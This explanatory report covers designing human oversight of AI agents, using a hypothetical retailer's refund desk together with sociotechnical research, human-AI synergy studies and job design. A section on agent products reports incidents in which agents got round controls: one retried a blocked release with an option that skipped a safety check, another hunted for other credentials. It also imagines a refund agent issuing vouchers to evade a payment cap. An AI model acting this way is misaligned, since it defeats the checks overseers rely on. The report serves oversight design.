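Conditions also differed between the faces, which were in the same seam but at neighboring pits. The coal averaged 26 inches thick on the composite face and 21 on the conventional one, so their raw outputs of 5.3 and 3.5 tons per man per shift were not comparable. The researchers therefore estimated what each face could have produced. The haulage that carried coal away was also less effective on the conventional face, and allowing for this cuts the composite face's advantage from 28 to 17 percentage points. The full allowance may be too generous, because managers kept taking men off haulage maintenance to help faces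 that had fallen behind. Trist's later summary of the Durham work understates these differences, describing a comparison face "similar in every respect" except its work organization.

The most serious weakness is that pay and organization changed together. The composite team was paid for the whole job, with 42% of possible earnings depending on output, so nobody gained by leaving work for others. A new pay scheme alone might have removed much of the made work. The comparison of two composite teams holds pay constant, but it tests only rotation within self-organizing teams, and rotation had a small effect on output. This comparison can't show how much of the larger gap came from pay.

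Neither comparison fully tested joint optimization, because the faces used the same technology and differed only in the social part. Grote and colleagues report that critics have often accused sociotechnical designers of taking technology as given and then recommending self-managing teams. An employer can change the software around an agent far more easily than a mine operator can change machinery, so the employer has more opportunity to design both the social and technical parts.

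The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, but it had other priorities. Many companies tried sociotechnical redesigns, including self-managing teams, in the 1970s. Mumford concludes that few succeeded in the long term, because bureaucracy seemed safer.

### Four ways to divide the work

Anyone who automates part of a job has to decide which tasks people will keep. Grote and colleagues distinguish four approaches:

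- **Cost:** each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply, the person or the machine. The calculation leaves out costs that are hard to quantify, such as lost know-how.
- **Leftovers:** designers automate whatever they can and give people the rest, as in Bainbridge's account.
- **Comparison:** each task goes to whichever supposedly does it better.
- **Complementarity:** designers look for what people and machines can achieve together that neither could alone, and create the working conditions that people need to contribute.

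Under the cost and leftover rules, the person's job is a by-product of the technical design. The refund desk is a typical result of the leftover rule. The agent can do every step of a claim, but someone still has to answer for mistakes, so the retailer adds an approval step and assigns a person to it.

Grote and colleagues object to the comparison rule because people who are too slow to run a process may also be unable to supervise it in real time. Bainbridge makes much the same argument, and it applies equally to the leftover rule.

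The argument assumes that supervising requires about as much speed and skill as doing the work, which isn't true of the simplest checks. Whether an approval job is possible depends on whether

n × c ≤ T

where n is the number of items to check, c is the time a proper check takes, and T is the reviewers' total working time. At the refund desk, n × c is 50 hours a day and T is eight. The retailer could send the reviewer only 160 claims, redesign the screen so that a check takes less than half a minute, or employ seven reviewers. It could also combine smaller changes of each kind. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would only increase c.

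Such choices are easiest to make before anyone builds the system. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends dividing the tasks in an explicit stage early in the design, with the eventual users taking part. Before the retailer settles on 1,000 claims a day, reviewers could then point out that each check takes three minutes.

### The KOMPASS criteria

KOMPASS is a Swiss method for complementary design, which Grote and colleagues developed for automated production. It has criteria for the interaction between person and machine, for the person's whole task, and for the wider work system, where one aim is to deal with variances (departures from what the process should produce) at their source. The criteria for human-machine interaction start from the idea that a person must be able to understand, predict and influence an automated process. There are four, which might apply to the refund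 desk as follows:

| Criterion | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Process transparency | The person can follow what the machine is doing and what it will do next | The reviewer sees which order the agent found and which rule it applied |
| Dynamic coupling | The person can vary how tightly the machine's pace and procedure bind them | The reviewer can set a hard claim aside without holding up the others |
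| Decision authority | The person has the power to make the decisions that control requires | A rejection stops the payment, and the agent can't simply propose it again |
| Flexibility | The division of tasks can change with circumstances | The reviewer can take over a type of claim that the agent has started getting wrong |

Transparency and decision authority closely resemble the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. Dynamic coupling and flexibility add factors that a list of the reviewer's powers can miss, such as the pace of work. A reviewer may be authorized to reject a claim but unable to check it properly if the next one appears after 29 seconds, whether or not the review is finished.

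The criteria come from theories of psychological and technical control, so their value for AI agents is inferred. The method also assumes, as Grote and colleagues expected, that people are better at ill-defined problems and machines at well-defined ones. That assumption is less reliable now that language models handle many ill-defined problems, so an employer has to find out where its reviewers improve the work.

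### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

On average, people and AI together do better than people alone (by a Hedges' g of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (by 0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. These figures come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The shortfall may have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

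The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another with the same design, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

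In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does at a checkpoint. A retailer whose agent outperforms its reviewers might therefore get more decisions right without them.

However, a reviewer can reduce losses even while lowering accuracy. The refund agent alone gets 990 of 1,000 payments right. The attentive reviewer in the earlier example stops nine of the ten wrong payments but also about 50 good ones, so together they get about 950 right. The reviewer still reduces the total loss, not counting the reviewer's wages, if a wrong payment costs the retailer more than 5.5 times as much as stopping a good one.

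Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen at a particular checkpoint.

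Many of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback on the right answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, combinations performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they got both, the estimate was a gain of 0.30, though a small loss is also compatible with the data. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, a retailer can easily tell reviewers which of the payments they approved later turned out to be wrong.

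Being able to question the AI may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, which got 71% right by itself, raised their performance by an estimated 24 percentage points. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got 39% right by itself, raised it by an estimated 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

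Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an earlier data set of 1,621 people, in which some people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without the advice. A reviewer who can only approve or reject is similarly limited. But the two data sets involved different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the difference.

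Another approach combines judgments that people and AI have made separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. This advantage would shrink if people anchored on the agent's answer.

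People and AI can also do different parts of the work, which is closer to complementary design, but researchers have seldom tested this. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks beforehand. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labor did better than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because they tested many features and the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways. At the refund desk, the agent could pay routine claims by itself, and the reviewer could handle from start to finish the claims that depend on whether a customer's story is believable.

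## Deciding where human judgment belongs in a workflow

To divide the work this way, the retailer has to know which claims are routine and what can go wrong with the others. Sociotechnical researchers have a method for this called variance analysis, in which the analyst lists the ways a process goes wrong, works out where each one starts and who could stop it, and only then decides where people should step in.

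According to Kleiner (1999), in *Macroergonomic Analysis and Design for Improved Safety and Quality Performance*, traditional quality control checked a process's inputs and outputs for variances, or departures from what the process should produce. Later approaches added checks during the process. A reviewer who approves each refund just before payment is doing the traditional kind of inspection, because by then the agent has already found the order and worked out the amount.

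### The nine steps

The method comes from the Hunsfoss paper and pulp mill in Norway, where workers, technicians and supervisors formed a group in the 1960s to diagnose what was going wrong in their own part of the plant. Trist condenses it into nine steps. A retailer might apply them to its refund desk as follows:

1. Survey the main technical and social features of the system. The retailer describes the agent, the screen, the queue, the reviewers and how it pays them.
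2. Identify the operations that change the material or product, whether people or machines carry them out. Here the material is a claim, and the operations are the agent's five steps, from reading the claim to writing to the customer.
3. Find the key variances and how they affect each other. A variance is key if it significantly affects both the output (its quantity or quality) and the costs of producing it (operating or social). A spelling mistake in a letter is not key. A wrongly matched order is, and it also leads to a wrong amount and a misleading letter.
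4. Draw up a table showing how far the workers, supervisors and managers control each key variance, and which variances come in from outside or pass on to someone else.
5. Ask the people in the system how they see their roles, what else they could do and what prevents them. A reviewer might reveal that the order history takes a minute to load, so nobody opens it.
6. Examine the support functions, in this case the software team that maintains the agent.
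7. Examine the suppliers and users of the work. Claims arrive through a web form, and the complaints department deals with payments that went wrong.
8. Consider management's policies and plans, such as a bonus for speed or a plan to double the number of claims.
9. Return to earlier steps as often as necessary, until the analysis produces proposals for a new design.

Here the retailer starts with what goes wrong, whereas under the leftover rule it would have started with what the agent can't do. The remedy may not involve the reviewer. If customers often leave out their order number, the easiest way to prevent wrong matches is probably to make that field compulsory on the web form.

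Kleiner separates variances that enter with the inputs, such as a missing order number, from those that arise during the process. For the latter, Kleiner uses quality expert W. Edwards Deming's distinction between common causes, which produce the ordinary variation of a working process, and special causes, which are abnormal. Special causes need attention first. The refund agent's steady 1% of errors has common causes, while a faulty update that triples the error rate is a special cause. It makes little sense to redesign the reviewer's job before dealing with the update.

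### Principles for placing a checkpoint

A variance table shows where problems start but not who should handle them. In *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, Cherns (1976) drew nine principles from the Tavistock work and argued for them on grounds of efficiency and reliability rather than morality. Four of them apply directly to checkpoints.

The best-known principle is to control a variance as close as possible to where it arises. Mumford says that the group that experiences a problem should solve it, rather than another group such as supervisors. The refund desk doesn't follow this principle with wrongly matched orders. The agent makes the mistake at its second step, but the reviewer sees it only at the fourth. A check right after the search would need to compare only the customer, the product and the order number.

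Cherns also held that information should go first to the people who need it to act. Mumford contrasts this with bureaucratic companies, which collect figures on a group's performance and send them to its managers. If the complaints department reports wrong payments only in a monthly summary for management, reviewers can't learn from them.

Boundaries between groups belong where the work naturally breaks, such as at a change of time or technology, and shouldn't stop people from sharing what they know. At the refund desk, reviewers know which claims look odd, the complaints department knows which payments were wrong, and the software team controls the agent's instructions. The reviewer's name is on every approval, so reviewers are responsible for decisions even though the other two groups have most of the relevant knowledge.

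Finally, designers should specify only what is essential. Mumford notes that people often take this to mean giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. A retailer could require reviewers to establish that a customer is entitled to the money, without dictating which screens to open or in what order. A fixed checklist would suit the claims its designers had in mind, which are largely the ones software can check.

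Cherns wrote this principle for people, and it's doubtful that it extends to agents. Experienced reviewers given a loose objective can fill the gaps because they know what the retailer wants. An agent also fills the gaps, but possibly in ways nobody intended. The retailer may therefore want to keep its reviewers' instructions loose but set tight limits for its agent.

### The refund desk, variance by variance

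Here is how the retailer's table might look for five key variances:

| Variance | Where it arises | Where it first shows | Who or what can recognize it | Can the retailer undo it? | Control that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order matched | When the agent searches for the order | In the order record, before payment | Software that compares customer, product and order number | Partly: it can ask for the money back, but can't recall details sent to a stranger | Automatic rule |
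| Duplicate claim | When a customer claims twice | In the payment history, before payment | Software | Usually, by deducting it from a later refund | Automatic rule |
| Fraud | With the customer, before the agent starts | Sometimes in the customer's past claims, often nowhere | An experienced reviewer who can see those claims | Rarely | Human decision on suspicious claims, and sampling |
| Policy exception | When the written rules don't fit the case | When the agent applies the rules | A reviewer who knows what the rules are for | A refusal, yes; a payment, rarely | Limit on the agent, then human decision |
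| Wrong amount | When the agent works out what the retailer owes | On comparison with the price paid | Payment software if the amount is above the price; otherwise a reviewer | An underpayment, easily; an overpayment is seldom worth pursuing | Limit on the agent, and sampling |

Only fraud and policy exceptions routinely call for human judgment. A person adds little to the check for duplicates, because software can consistently compare each claim with every past payment. Policy exceptions do need a person. Suppose a customer returns a coat two days late because the courier lost it for a week. The written rule excludes the claim, and somebody has to decide whether the retailer wants to enforce the rule in this case.

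The retailer now makes four changes. Software confirms that the order belongs to the customer and contains the product, and it allows one refund per item bought. The payment system rejects any refund above the price paid. The agent may pay by itself only when a claim meets every written condition, and otherwise it passes the claim to a reviewer. Claims with warning signs, such as a customer's fifth "lost" parcel this year, also go to a reviewer.

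Suppose this sends the reviewer 25 claims a day that the rules don't settle, ten suspicious ones, and five that customers dispute after an automatic rule has stopped them. The reviewer then makes 40 decisions a day instead of 1,000, and also checks ten randomly chosen claims that the agent paid on its own. If the 40 harder claims take nine minutes each and the sampled ones three, the work takes six and a half hours, which leaves an hour and a half of an eight-hour day for breaks and unaided practice.

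The risk that remains depends on how many errors of each kind there are and how well each control works. For each variance, the expected number of wrong payments that still go out is

n × (1 − a × d)

where n is the number of wrong payments the agent would otherwise make, a is the share of them that the control stops or sends to the reviewer, and d is the share of those that the reviewer recognizes. Where a rule stops the payment without a reviewer, d is 1.

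Suppose the rules and limits stop 90% of wrong matches, 95% of duplicates and 75% of wrong amounts. The reviewer receives 90% of the policy exceptions that the agent would have paid wrongly, and gets 90% of those right. Fraud is harder. Half of it shows warning signs, and the reviewer recognizes 60% of what arrives, since a practiced liar may have perfectly good paperwork. The ten wrong payments a day would then come out like this:

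| Variance | Wrong payments proposed | Stopped by a rule or limit | Stopped by the reviewer | Still paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order matched | 3 | 2.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Duplicate claim | 2 | 1.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Wrong amount | 2 | 1.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Policy exception | 2 | – | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Fraud | 1 | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All | 10 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

These figures are invented, and a real retailer would have to measure its own, but they illustrate how the work changes. Two wrong payments a day still go out, compared with more than eight when the reviewer properly checks 160 claims at random. About one in 17 of the claims that now need a decision would have led to a wrong payment, instead of one in 100, so errors are common enough that the reviewer keeps expecting them.

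Counting payments can also mislead, because a wrong match that sends someone's address to a stranger may do more harm than several small frauds, even though the table shows more unstopped fraud. The retailer can reduce that harm without extra review by leaving addresses out of its letters.

Honest customers bear some of the remaining risk, because an automatic rule will stop some valid claims. The five disputes a day come only from customers who object. Others will give up without telling the retailer.

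About 950 claims a day now go through without human review, and the random sample stops almost none of the errors among them. With 1.6 wrong payments a day, ten daily checks would find one roughly every two months. The sample is meant to detect changes in the error rate. If a bad update raises the rate to 5%, ten checks have a 40% chance of including at least one error on the first day, and 50 checks over five days have a 92% chance. By then more than 200 wrong payments may have gone out. The retailer would do better to check 60 claims on the day after each update, which takes three hours and has a 95% chance of finding an error if the rate has risen to 5%.

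### Letting operators fix faults

In the new design, reviewers still only decide claims. If they notice that the agent keeps misreading one kind of receipt, they have to report the problem and wait for the software team to fix it. Factories faced a similar choice when they introduced computer-controlled machines.

In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines through a change from specialist control to operator control. At first, the operators ran and watched the machines but left problems to engineers or other specialists, which was the more common arrangement at the time. After the change, they dealt with most problems themselves. Downtime fell, especially on high-variance machines, where more went wrong. Operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt under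 less pressure.

One explanation is that operators who can fix a fault don't have to wait for an engineer. Another is that by fixing faults they learn what causes them, and so prevent some of them. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001), a later study of complex machinery, supports the learning explanation. Operators had received more responsibility for managing faults, but performance hadn't risen as expected, apparently because they lacked feedback. After they began to receive specific, prompt feedback on the faults they could correct, machine use rose and they called engineers out less and less. Operators reported no change in their motivation, but said that knowledge spread more widely and that expensive mistakes had become less likely.

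So authority without information achieved little, as one would expect from Cherns's principle about information. A retailer that lets reviewers correct the agent should also tell them promptly which errors they could have corrected.

Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002), in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty*, dispute the common belief that empowerment always improves performance. The 1990 result suggests why, since operators have few faults to fix or learn from when their machine is predictable. By that reasoning, reviewers would gain most from wider powers while the agent is new, after updates, and on the kinds of claim that vary most.

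Rewriting an agent's instructions calls for more caution than clearing a jam in one assembly machine, because the change affects how the agent handles hundreds of claims a day. Someone who can both change the rules and approve payments is also well placed to commit fraud. The retailer could let reviewers correct individual cases and tighten the agent's limits immediately, but require a second person's agreement and a trial run on old claims before anyone loosens those limits.

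### How agent products divide decisions

Makers of coding agents have arrived at some of the same controls in a different way, mostly by sorting actions according to how much damage each type could do. Examples include Magentic-UI's labels for irreversible actions and Claude Code's auto mode.

Anthropic describes three tiers of agent actions in auto mode. In the first, the agent can always use tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and can do whatever the user has specifically allowed, though auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one covering every Python script. In the second, the agent can edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control, which records every change. Everything else, such as running commands or fetching web pages, goes to a second AI model that approves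 or blocks it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, this model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in testing. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

Whether auto mode is good enough depends on what it replaces. Anthropic recommends it to people who would otherwise switch the prompts off, and warns against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The automatic reviewer may well be more careful than users who accept 93% of prompts.

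Auto mode brings in a person when the automatic reviewer repeatedly blocks the agent. After each block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed, or ends the session if no user is present. That one question is about a task that has clearly run into trouble, so it is much more likely to deserve attention than the hundredth routine prompt.

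Tiers of this kind would do little for the refund desk. All 1,000 payments are the same type of action, so a rule based on type would send the reviewer all of them or none. Whether a refund is good or bad depends on the order, the customer and the amount, and the retailer identifies these factors only by asking how a payment can be wrong. Tiers suit a coding agent better because its actions range from reading a file to deleting a database. Even there, the agent can make a harmful change to a file in the project folder, and under the middle tier the user has to find it later.

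A sandbox isolates the agent's tools from anything they could damage, which limits the harm whatever the cause. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A refund agent needs access to the payment system, but the retailer could first run each new version in a sandbox on last week's claims and compare the results with what it actually paid.

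A designer can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. If a retailer holds refund payments until evening, it can cancel a wrong one at no cost. It also has to hold the letter telling the customer that the money is coming, since that is hard to take back. Customers wait a few hours longer, which hardly matters for most refunds.

Holding payments also allows batch review, in which one person looks at the day's payments together. Some variances are visible only this way. Six refunds to one address look unremarkable when they arrive an hour apart among hundreds of others, but stand out in a list sorted by address. However, a single "approve all" button makes it even easier to rubber-stamp payments. The screen should group payments by what might be wrong with them and let the reviewer hold a few while releasing the rest.

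Plan approval adds little for single refunds, because the agent follows the same five steps each time. It is more useful when the agent is given a new kind of work. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, for example, someone can approve one plan for all the kettle claims, including who qualifies, how much they receive and which cases go to a person. Because that one decision governs several hundred payments, a mistake could affect them all, so the retailer should check the first few before the agent pays the rest.

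### Failures that nobody has listed

A variance table can contain only failures that someone has thought of. In a paper mill, the same machines fail in much the same ways for years, but agents are newer and less predictable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often disagree on how to characterize even a single agent's failures, or how to estimate their frequency. Language models may invent answers, lose track of a long task, or respond differently when the wording changes slightly. A list of known errors will therefore soon be out of date.

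Agents can also get around the controls. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent's command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent ran into a login error and looked for other credentials. Similarly, a refund agent that can't pay more than the price of the coat might issue a goodwill voucher for the difference. The retailer's table doesn't cover vouchers because the retailer was thinking about payments.

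The sociotechnical researcher Calvin Pava raised a related objection in 1986, as Austrom and Ordowich recount in *North American Design of Nonroutine Work Systems (1980s–1990s)*. He argued that the nine steps rest on assumptions that fail for much office work. The method assumes that inputs and outputs are definable, that work flows in sequence, and that problems pass in one direction from each stage of the work to the next. Research and development, for example, doesn't fit these assumptions. Trist himself came to think that reliance on the nine steps had held the field back.

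Pava proposed mapping deliberations instead, meaning the exchanges in which people work out an unclear issue. For each one, the analyst records the topic, where people discuss it, who takes part and who should. Suppose a coding agent is rebuilding a company's payment software. Nobody can list in advance every way the code might go wrong, but the company can foresee that people will have to decide what counts as a completed payment and whether the new version is ready to replace the old one. Checkpoints belong at those decisions, and the person who runs the payment system should take part along with the developer who instructed the agent.

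Pava accepted that the older method still suited routine office work, and Austrom and Ordowich mention its successful use in airline-ticket processing. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the Digital Coal Mines* describes how Pava matched forms of organization to the work, with self-managing teams for routine work, project teams for mixed work, and temporary coalitions of the people concerned for nonroutine work. An employer could likewise use variance tables for its refund agent, whose work is closer to ticket processing than to research, and deliberations for its coding agents.

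Even for routine work, the retailer needs some controls that don't depend on knowing the failure in advance. Capping the total value the agent can give away in a day, including vouchers, and denying it access to systems it doesn't need both limit the loss from any cause. Random sampling can find errors that nobody predicted, provided the reviewer checks everything the agent did for a claim and not just the payment. But sampling is slow; if a new kind of error affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of ten claims a day will take 100 days on average to include an affected claim. The cap has to be low enough that the retailer can afford the losses that build up before then.

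Cherns's last principle is that a design is never finished. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* connects this with specifying only the essentials, since both leave options open for future jobholders and circumstances. Anyone who finds an error that fits no row should be able to add a row for it, and the retailer should review the whole table whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or instructions. Such a table covers less when the agent's work is less routine, so the employer has to rely more on limits, delays and reversible actions.

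## Job variety and the quality of oversight work

A variance table helps the retailer decide which claims need a person, but the retailer also has to decide what else that person does all day. Someone who spends eight hours on nearly identical approvals struggles to pay attention and learns little about why claims go wrong. Researchers have studied job variety, the range of tasks and skills a job requires, since the 1960s. They have mostly asked whether variety makes people more satisfied, and much less often whether it helps them catch errors.

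### What people need from the work itself

Employers and unions usually negotiate over pay, safety and job security. Fred Emery, who had redefined the sociotechnical goal as joint optimization, argued that people also need certain things from the work itself. Trist lists six:

1. The work makes reasonable demands, beyond sheer endurance, and has some variety.
2. People can learn on the job and go on learning.
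3. They have an area of decision-making that they can call their own.
4. Others at work give them some support, and recognize the value of what they do.
5. They can relate the work to their life outside it, so that it has meaning and dignity.
6. The job leads to a desirable future, which doesn't have to mean promotion.

A reviewer who approves 1,000 refunds a day has a job with almost none of these qualities. The work mainly requires endurance, and the reviewer rarely finds out which approvals were mistakes. The job also has poor prospects, because the retailer may automate the approvals next.

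These requirements shaped the Norwegian experiments of the 1960s, and a 1976 Norwegian law gave workers the right to demand jobs that meet them. An employer can't tell whether a job meets them just by asking people if they are content. Trist points out that someone who expects no chance to learn soon "forgets" having wanted one, and that many workers can't judge a redesigned job until they have tried it. Some people also don't want more variety or responsibility.

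### Scoring the refund reviewer's job

Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, turned similar ideas into a score. Their questionnaire measures five features of a job on a scale from 1 to 7, and combines them as follows:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Scores range from 1 to 343. The formula is based on a theory that people are motivated when they find their work meaningful, feel responsible for the results, and know what the results are. Variety, identity and significance all add meaning, and one can make up for another, so the formula averages them. Autonomy creates responsibility, and feedback provides knowledge of results. Because the theory requires all three states of mind, the formula multiplies that average by the autonomy and feedback scores, so a very low score for either pulls down the total.

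The table gives invented ratings, for illustration, to three versions of the refund reviewer's job. In the first version, the reviewer approves every payment. In the second, the reviewer decides the 40 claims a day identified by the variance analysis. The third adds work on complaints and on the agent's mistakes, and the reviewer learns how past decisions turned out.

| Feature | Meaning | Approving everything | Deciding 40 hard claims | Mixed job with feedback |
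|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job calls for different activities and skills | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Task identity | The person completes a whole piece of work | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Task significance | The work matters to other people | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | The person decides when and how to do the work | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Feedback | Doing the work shows the person how well they do it | 1 | 1 | 5 |
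| **Motivating potential** | | **5** | **19** | **133** |
| **Simple average** | | **2.2** | **3.8** | **5.2** |

For comparison, when supervisors rated jobs in the businesses that Hackman and Oldham studied, the average score was 134. Outside observers' ratings averaged 100.

The two ways of combining the ratings lead to different priorities. Under the formula, a job deciding only hard claims still scores poorly, because the reviewer never learns who was telling the truth. Raising only the feedback rating from 1 to 5 would multiply that job's score by five but add just 0.8 to the simple average.

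The evidence favors the simple average. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* found support for the five features and their links with how people respond to their work. It found no support for multiplying the ratings and recommends adding them instead. The retailer can therefore use the five features as a checklist, without assuming that a job with little feedback is worthless even if the rest of it is good.

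The result also depends on who does the rating. When employees and supervisors rated the same jobs, their ratings had a median correlation of only 0.51 across the features, and supervisors rated the work as more significant than employees did. Hackman and Oldham advise getting ratings from at least two sources. A manager who bought the agent may well consider approving its payments more important than the reviewer does.

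### The SMART model applied to oversight

SMART is a newer model of good work, published by Parker and Knight in 2024. The letters stand for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Compared with Hackman and Oldham's formula, it gives more room to relationships, and it asks whether people can cope with the workload. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, applied it to people who oversee AI, with examples from a grading system:

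| Characteristic | What it covers in oversight | Example from grading |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Using varied skills and contributing something meaningful | A separate area for students who narrowly failed |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI, one's own role and one's results | A display of how a change to the grading scheme alters the marks |
| Autonomous | Choosing when and how to check | Tools for sorting answers or saving them for later |
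| Relational | Contact with colleagues, with the people affected and perhaps with the AI | A page for sharing unusual answers with other graders |
| Tolerable | A manageable workload and no conflicting duties | Asking the AI to regrade an answer instead of correcting it by hand |

The examples come from four workshops, each with three psychologists or computer scientists who had graded tests before. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Then they discussed what had helped or hindered them, and in another session they designed a better interface on paper.

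Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later decided that this was inefficient and that their goal was unachievable. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. All four groups therefore added ways to pick out the tests most worth checking. Two also left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, which in Baum and Laux's terms turned a gate into a switch.

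The kind of error people looked for also affected how they felt. One participant checked answers that had received full marks, took points away, and felt guilty toward the students. Another in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience. Refund reviewers who only look for payments to refuse may come to feel guilty too. The retailer could also give them disputes from honest customers whom an automatic rule has turned away.

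Faas and colleagues connect this to the conditions for effective oversight. Stimulating work helps people stay attentive, mastering the work gives them the knowledge they need, and a satisfying job makes them more likely to want to do it properly. But they warn that improving one characteristic can harm another. For example, some participants wanted the AI to appear as a colleague, in one design as a dancing penguin, which might make the work more sociable but the reviewer less critical. The workshops produced ideas and paper sketches but did not test whether any of them help people find more errors.

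### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

In their 2026 field study, Faas and colleagues followed people who did oversight as part of their ordinary job. A university statistics course gave its 159 students an AI assistant to help with weekly exercises. For three months, the course's eight tutors each read at least five anonymized conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They also taught classes and graded exercises.

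One researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings. The tutors filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in workshops after six and 12 weeks.

The tutors had no serious complaints about the workload or their freedom to organize it, but they found the reading repetitive, "boring" and "tedious", and one reached the point of not wanting to read any more. They couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and for the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. They also missed contact with students, which for many was the point of being a tutor. One said the problem was that oversight was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

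In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | Seven tutors valued the control, though the work still felt repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created "a sense of community", and some tutors wanted to include students |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors welcomed the comments but wanted them sooner and more often |
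| A revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work, but wanted continuous improvement instead of one change |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors could address specific problems, but felt little connection because students were anonymous and couldn't reply |

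In the questionnaires, ratings for mastery rose for every tutor but one, whose rating stayed the same. On relationships, all but one tutor rated the task as equally or less sociable than before, even though they praised the sharing page in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task still offered. Tutors also found the work somewhat less tolerable over time, perhaps because their other duties grew toward the end of term.

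The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this if the feedback rarely reaches the system. Nor can it fix the lack of an agreed standard for exactly how the assistant should behave. Without one, tutors gave contradictory feedback, noticed this, and asked for guidance. Two refund reviewers who disagree about late returns would have the same problem. Until the retailer sets a policy, nobody can tell which of them is wrong or measure their hit rates.

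This is a small study of one course. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and all six changes came at once, so their separate effects are uncertain. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. Its most useful evidence is about how people experienced the work over several months, which short experiments can't show. Oversight was a small part of these tutors' jobs, and Faas and colleagues expect that contact with other people matters more when someone does little besides oversight.

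### Fatigue among people who supervise AI

Removing routine cases makes a job more interesting, but can also make it more tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives the share as 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. Participants described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

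Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of "brain fry," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* reports that a high level of oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People felt more productive as they adopted up to three AI tools, but less productive beyond that.

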